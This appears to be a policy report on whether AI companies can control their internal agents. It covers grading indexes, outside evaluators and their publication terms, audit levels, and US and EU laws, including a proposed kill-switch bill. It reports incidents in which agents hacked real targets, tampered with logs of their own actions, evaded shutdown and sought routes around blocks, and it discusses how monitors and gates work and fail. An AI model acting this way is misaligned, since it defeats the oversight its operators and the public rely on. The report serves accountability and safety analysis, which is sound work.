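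The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted the summer's disclosures with what the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee in 2023. Sam Altman said that OpenAI made "significant efforts" to build safety into its systems "at all levels". Dario Amodei said Anthropic aimed to lead by example in making AI systems safer and more controllable. The break-ins show that the effort wasn't enough, but they don't prove either statement false, because both were promises of effort.

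By late 2026 the companies sounded much less confident. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that on 30 November Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits, evaluators stationed inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

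David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If Sacks is right, the companies have a commercial reason to sound frightened, and their general warnings deserve less weight.

Their specific admissions are harder to explain that way. OpenAI revealed that staff had let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic revealed that it had overlooked a break-in for months, though neither gained anything by doing so. People with less to gain from new rules also describe gaps. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, according to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite.

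The claim is true of OpenAI and Anthropic by their own accounts, at least for the period before their August repairs. There is less public evidence about Google and Meta, with one disclosed case of unauthorised access each. For xAI, the claim rests mostly on a lack of disclosure.

### Who has to prove it?

Some people think the study doesn't need to show that companies cannot control their AI, because a company that builds something dangerous should have to show that it is safe. People who live next to a nuclear power station, for example, don't have to prove that the reactor will melt down. By that standard, a company that hasn't published evidence of safety has failed, even if it has such evidence in private.

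Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was on the Future of Life Institute's panel, takes this view. Euronews (2025) quoted him as wanting proof that companies could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. The comparison is a bit loose, since estimates like one in ten are usually guesses about the whole development of advanced AI, not a single year.

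Russell's standard is also extremely demanding. A company would need about 300 million years without a failure to show a risk that low with 95% confidence from experience alone. The practical alternative is to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a model makes one serious attempt a year to escape control and has to get past four safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all four fail once in a hundred million attempts, which meets Russell's standard.

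The safeguards probably aren't independent. If three of them rely on the same monitor and fail whenever it does, the risk becomes one in 10,000. Several of Guidelight's practices share a monitor, so a company could score 5 out of 5 on all six and still be far from Russell's figure.

A reader can think a standard of one in a hundred million is unreasonable and still want more than the companies have now, such as a catch rate.

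### What the other indexes add

Groups other than Guidelight have also given AI companies low grades. The Future of Life Institute published a broader index a month before Guidelight's study, and Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' written safety policies in December 2025.

| | Guidelight's assessment | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI's policy study |
|---|---|---|---|
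| What it grades | Six control practices | 37 indicators of safety in general | Written policies, on 65 criteria |
| Companies | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Scorers | Guidelight's staff | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers |
| Evidence | Public | Mostly public, plus a survey | The published policies |
| Best result | 2.50 out of 5, C+ (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 2.66 out of 4.3, C+ (Anthropic) | 34% (Anthropic) |
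| Worst result | 0.67, F (Meta) | 0.33, F (Mistral) | 8% (Cohere) |

Guidelight and the institute both gave Anthropic a C+, but the grades mean different things. Guidelight's C+ means that Anthropic earned half of the available points on six narrow practices. For the institute's index, each expert gave a letter grade for a whole area of safety, with no fixed weights for the indicators within it, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is 62% of the maximum of 4.3. On the same scale, Guidelight's 50% would be 2.15, a C, and SaferAI's 34% would be a D+.

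Anthropic's C+ in the index also depends little on control. Internal monitoring and control is one of four indicators under existential safety, which is one of the index's six areas. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, it would make up about 4% of the overall grade. Anthropic got a D+ in existential safety, and its C+ comes largely from higher grades in other areas, such as a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance.

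This explains most of the disagreement about Meta and xAI. Meta's lead in the index, 1.32 to 0.65, came from areas that Guidelight didn't grade. For example, xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexualised images of minors. Meta and xAI both got an F in existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in that area and Google came third, as they did in Guidelight's assessment.

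Agreement like this is useful, but it is easy to treat it as more evidence than it is. If three examiners agree on the marks for an exam paper, they probably marked it carefully. But if the student left a page blank, all three will give that page a zero without knowing whether the student didn't know the answers or ran out of time.

The same goes for an undisclosed safeguard. In the 60% row of the earlier table, if one grader finds that a company has disclosed nothing about a safeguard, the company is 71% likely to lack it. The figure is still 71% if three graders find this, because they all looked at the same lack of disclosure. Treating their findings as independent would wrongly raise it to 94%.

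The index also overlaps with the SaferAI study because the institute took its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own panel did the scoring. The graders also have similar worries. Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers, including Russell, are well known for their concern about advanced AI.

None of the three studies inspected a working safeguard, a point that eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes about the index. Evidence from inside the companies would add much more than a fourth scorecard based on the same documents.

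### Could the companies do better?

Guidelight's view that better controls are feasible is easy to believe, because companies could improve a lot just by copying one another. For example, Google would double its total score if it matched the best company on every practice. Stelling and colleagues did the same exercise with written policies and found that the median company scored 18%, while a company that adopted the industry's best commitment in each area would score 51%.

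Copying a commitment is easier than making it work, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also built new safeguards since July, including automatic stops and live monitors. They built them in weeks or months, which suggests that the missing safeguards didn't require a scientific breakthrough.

Some parts of controlling AI do look harder than others. In the SaferAI study, the best commitments on governance added up to 75%, perhaps because companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries. The best commitments on analysing and evaluating risk added up to only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this work may need methods that nobody has finished developing. Finding out how likely a model is to need shutting down takes longer than deciding who is allowed to shut it down.

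Stronger control is feasible, but full control may not be. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, wrote that AI's creators admit they can't fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them. That argument is only partly convincing for today's agents, because a gate that stops an agent from deleting a database works whether or not anyone knows why the agent tried to. Monitoring depends more on understanding, since a person or another system has to recognise the misbehaviour. One reviewer for the institute's index added that "detection is not prevention", a fair objection to a company that watches its agents but has no way to stop them.

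The doubts get more serious as models improve. Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal assumes that companies can control AI up to some level but may fail to beyond it. A study of what companies had published by August 2026 can't show where that level is.

Competition might also keep companies from controlling their AI. VandeHei and Allen concluded that the companies don't trust themselves or each other to keep control in an unregulated race. A company may skip a safeguard it is able to build if the work would take two months and a rival would use that time to get ahead. A rule that applies to every company might fix this problem, but more safety research won't.

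### "Rogue" and "control"

Another objection is to words like "rogue" and "escape." Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argued that they are convenient for AI companies because the public holds humans less responsible if it believes that agents act on their own. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do."

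This argument has a lot of merit. People chose to switch off the safeguards for these tests, left internet access open, and decided which records to read. A headline about a rogue model leaves those people out. Ahmed also quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a "shell game" in which the designer, the company deploying the system, its client and the user can each say that somebody else may be responsible.

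But Seth's description is too simple. Two of Anthropic's models had similar hacking assignments, and only one stopped when it realised that its target was real. If both were just doing what they were told, they should have done the same thing. Ahmed reports that after the British tests, the AI Security Institute said it was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting".

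Engineers need a way to say that an AI agent may look for another route when somebody blocks the first one. A faulty brake doesn't do that, and a team that thinks of an agent as an ordinary faulty part will build the wrong safeguards. Describing an agent's behaviour this way doesn't excuse its maker, just as saying that a dog bit a neighbour doesn't excuse the dog's owner.

Unlike "rogue", the word "control", as Guidelight uses it, makes clear that the company is being graded. But saying that a company "cannot" control its AI obscures the company's responsibility. OpenAI had a monitor that it could have run on the tests in July but didn't. Saying that OpenAI could not control its models makes this sound like a limit of the technology, but for those tests it was mostly a decision about where to use a tool the company already had.

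## Who outside the companies can check their controls?

The companies have let a few outside organisations see safeguards that Guidelight couldn't see, but they set most of the terms, including how much those organisations could publish. No American state or federal law yet requires the companies to open these controls to an independent auditor, though Illinois will from 2028.

### METR's pilot review

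On 19 May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which reviewed four of the five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models wrote as they worked. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

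METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that within months such operations would become harder to stop, and it planned a similar review for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies still decided which of their non-public facts METR could use. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It reported that nothing important was missing except where noted, but readers have to trust its judgement on that.

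Any company could have left the study partway through without the public hearing about it. Readers can't tell whether METR never asked xAI to take part, xAI refused, or xAI dropped out. Such exits could make the industry look better than it is, because a company has the most reason to leave when the findings are bad.

METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected which redactions it fought. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Although METR saw far more than Guidelight did, only Guidelight tells readers which company did worst.

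The companies also give METR access to their models and tokens, in effect letting it use the models for free. METR needs this access for its research. If METR fell out with a company, it would lose some of that access and the company would lose a reviewer.

### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026).

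The companies worried that evaluators working inside one company could take trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

The worry is reasonable, since a training method can be very valuable to a competitor. But another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a company's training rewards its models for hiding mistakes, the evaluator's main finding would be the details of that training, which are also a trade secret.

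Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

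Anthropic's exception for new firms is a weakness because the company needs more evaluators, and most of them will be new. A firm that wants to end its probation also has a reason to write a favorable first report.

The sources said both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced its deal with METR.

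### Evaluators inside the companies

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like" and says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. How much this matters depends on how often Anthropic requires redactions, and METR's first report should give some idea of that.

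Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, since an evaluator paid from a common fund wouldn't lose income by annoying one company.

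OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, roughly 500 working days in total. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a combined 18 working days.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether the safeguards would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

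- OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

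The rule about employees could matter a lot. If an engineer mentioned that staff routinely ignore a certain kind of alert, Apollo would need to find this in the records before publishing it, and people don't usually write down that they ignore alerts. The right to report a refusal helps, but readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which is useful for safety but isn't much of a check on OpenAI.

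### How much assurance an audit can give

An evaluator with a desk and a laptop at a company can still see only part of what the company does. The January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of confidence that a review can deserve, based on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take the company's word for.

At level 1, which was the best current practice when the paper came out, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 would let an auditor rule out any serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

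METR's pilot probably falls between levels 1 and 2. METR looked at whole companies and saw a lot of private information, but much of it came from the companies themselves. Employee-like access could bring a review to level 2, because the evaluator could search the records instead of asking for a summary.

The paper lists the kinds of access an auditor might need, including the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect its secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and potential buyers of a company already work under similar terms.

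It also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accounting firms. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could do these audits, including METR and Apollo, so they aren't neutral about whether audits are needed. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, also contributed to the paper.

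Access doesn't guarantee a good test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) raised similar doubts about the science, as well as about evaluators' independence. These problems are worse for predicting what a model might do than for checking a control. An ordinary security auditor could check, for example, whether an alarm reaches the person on duty.

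Even a good audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model or monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### What the law requires

Everything described so far is voluntary. The main laws and bills contain four kinds of requirement, and a company could meet one while falling far short of another.

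| Law or bill | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents | Independent audit | Shutdown order | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Every year from 2028 | No | Signed in July, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
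| EU AI Act | Mainly to the regulator | Without undue delay | The regulator can appoint experts | Can remove a model from the market | Enforcement powers began on 2 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Within 15 days | The government checks that a company obeyed an order | Yes | Bill introduced on 23 July |

The state laws mostly cover publication and incident reports. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries might fill some gaps in Guidelight's scorecard, but the law exempts them from public-records requests.

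New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to events that legally count as incidents. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with records of their own actions, which might have met that definition, but a company could argue that the risk of a catastrophe had barely changed.

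Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains. If the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. For example, a company whose framework says only that it "may consider" restricting a dangerous model could pass without restricting one.

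The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers now in force. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses only internally, provided they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A recall from the market wouldn't stop a company from running the model in its own data centre in the United States.

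#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Only the American bill, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would clearly let a government order a company to shut down a model it uses internally. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, but the draft is dated 13 July, before the attack was public.

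The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that sell access to models and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A model counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. A covered company's duties seem to extend to any model that expensive, including ones it hasn't released.

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act and would have to verify that it obeyed, inspecting its premises if necessary. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a fine that large would be hard to treat as a business cost.

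The bill has a large gap, though. It counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill didn't apply. The government could have replied that anything done on Hugging Face's servers was outside the test. California's narrower exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception in question. Copying that wording would mostly fix the problem.

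The Secretary also couldn't act until deciding that an incident had occurred, and any non-public information the company submitted would be exempt from disclosure. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

Congress has also considered audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

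#### The White House accord

All five companies that Guidelight graded, along with the chipmaker NVIDIA, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

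The accord goes further on paper than Illinois law, because it applies now and requires an outsider to assess whether the controls work. But it creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the accord also doesn't define who may do the assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors. But the criticism is correct, because a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, have it assess only two of them and announce that it had complied.

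OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access. Both companies had promised outside evaluation earlier in September, so neither needed the accord to take these steps.

The federal government also reviews some advanced models itself, under a separate voluntary framework. Semafor reported that the administration told companies it wouldn't publish the framework. Government reviewers may therefore learn a lot about a model while the public doesn't even know what they looked for.

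### Who could tell whether each practice works?

An evaluator inside the company could check whether its logs are complete by comparing them with its records of computing power. Every agent needs chips to run on, so if the chips ran 5,000 jobs last week and the logs cover only 4,700, the logs are incomplete. An Illinois audit could reveal this gap if the auditor gets both sets of records, but a published framework can't.

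To check how well a company's monitoring works, outsiders have to run their own tests with planted misbehaviour. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. METR's pilot also drew on an exercise in which testers attacked Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. The publication dispute matters most for these tests. A company has good reason to hide the attacks that worked, but it can safely let the evaluator publish the catch rate. If a review withholds both, the public knows roughly as much about the monitoring as Guidelight did in August.

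The simplest way to check gated actions is to have an agent try something forbidden, such as deleting a dummy database, and see whether anything stops it. Employee-like access should be enough if the company agrees to the test. None of the state laws clearly requires such a test. Incident reports might show that a gate had failed, but only after serious harm or something close to it.

To check circuit-breaking, an evaluator would need to watch a drill, preferably one the staff on duty didn't know about. Someone who had read only OpenAI's written procedure might not have predicted that staff would let a test continue after the alert on 27 June. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model, but it wouldn't require that a surge of warnings stop one automatically.

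The public can check much of a third-party review without access inside the companies if reviewers disclose the terms they worked under. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain its limits and the effect of any redactions. METR disclosed a lot about the terms of its pilot but would not have told readers if a company had left, so any future agreement should at least require the evaluator to name every company that started.

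An evaluator at Anthropic could probably find out in an afternoon whether the company has an unpublished containment plan, and METR should be free to report the answer. Finding out whether the plan works is harder. The evaluator would have to pick a model without warning, ask staff to shut down every copy, and then search the company's computers for any left running, because staff can miss one, as OpenAI's did in July.
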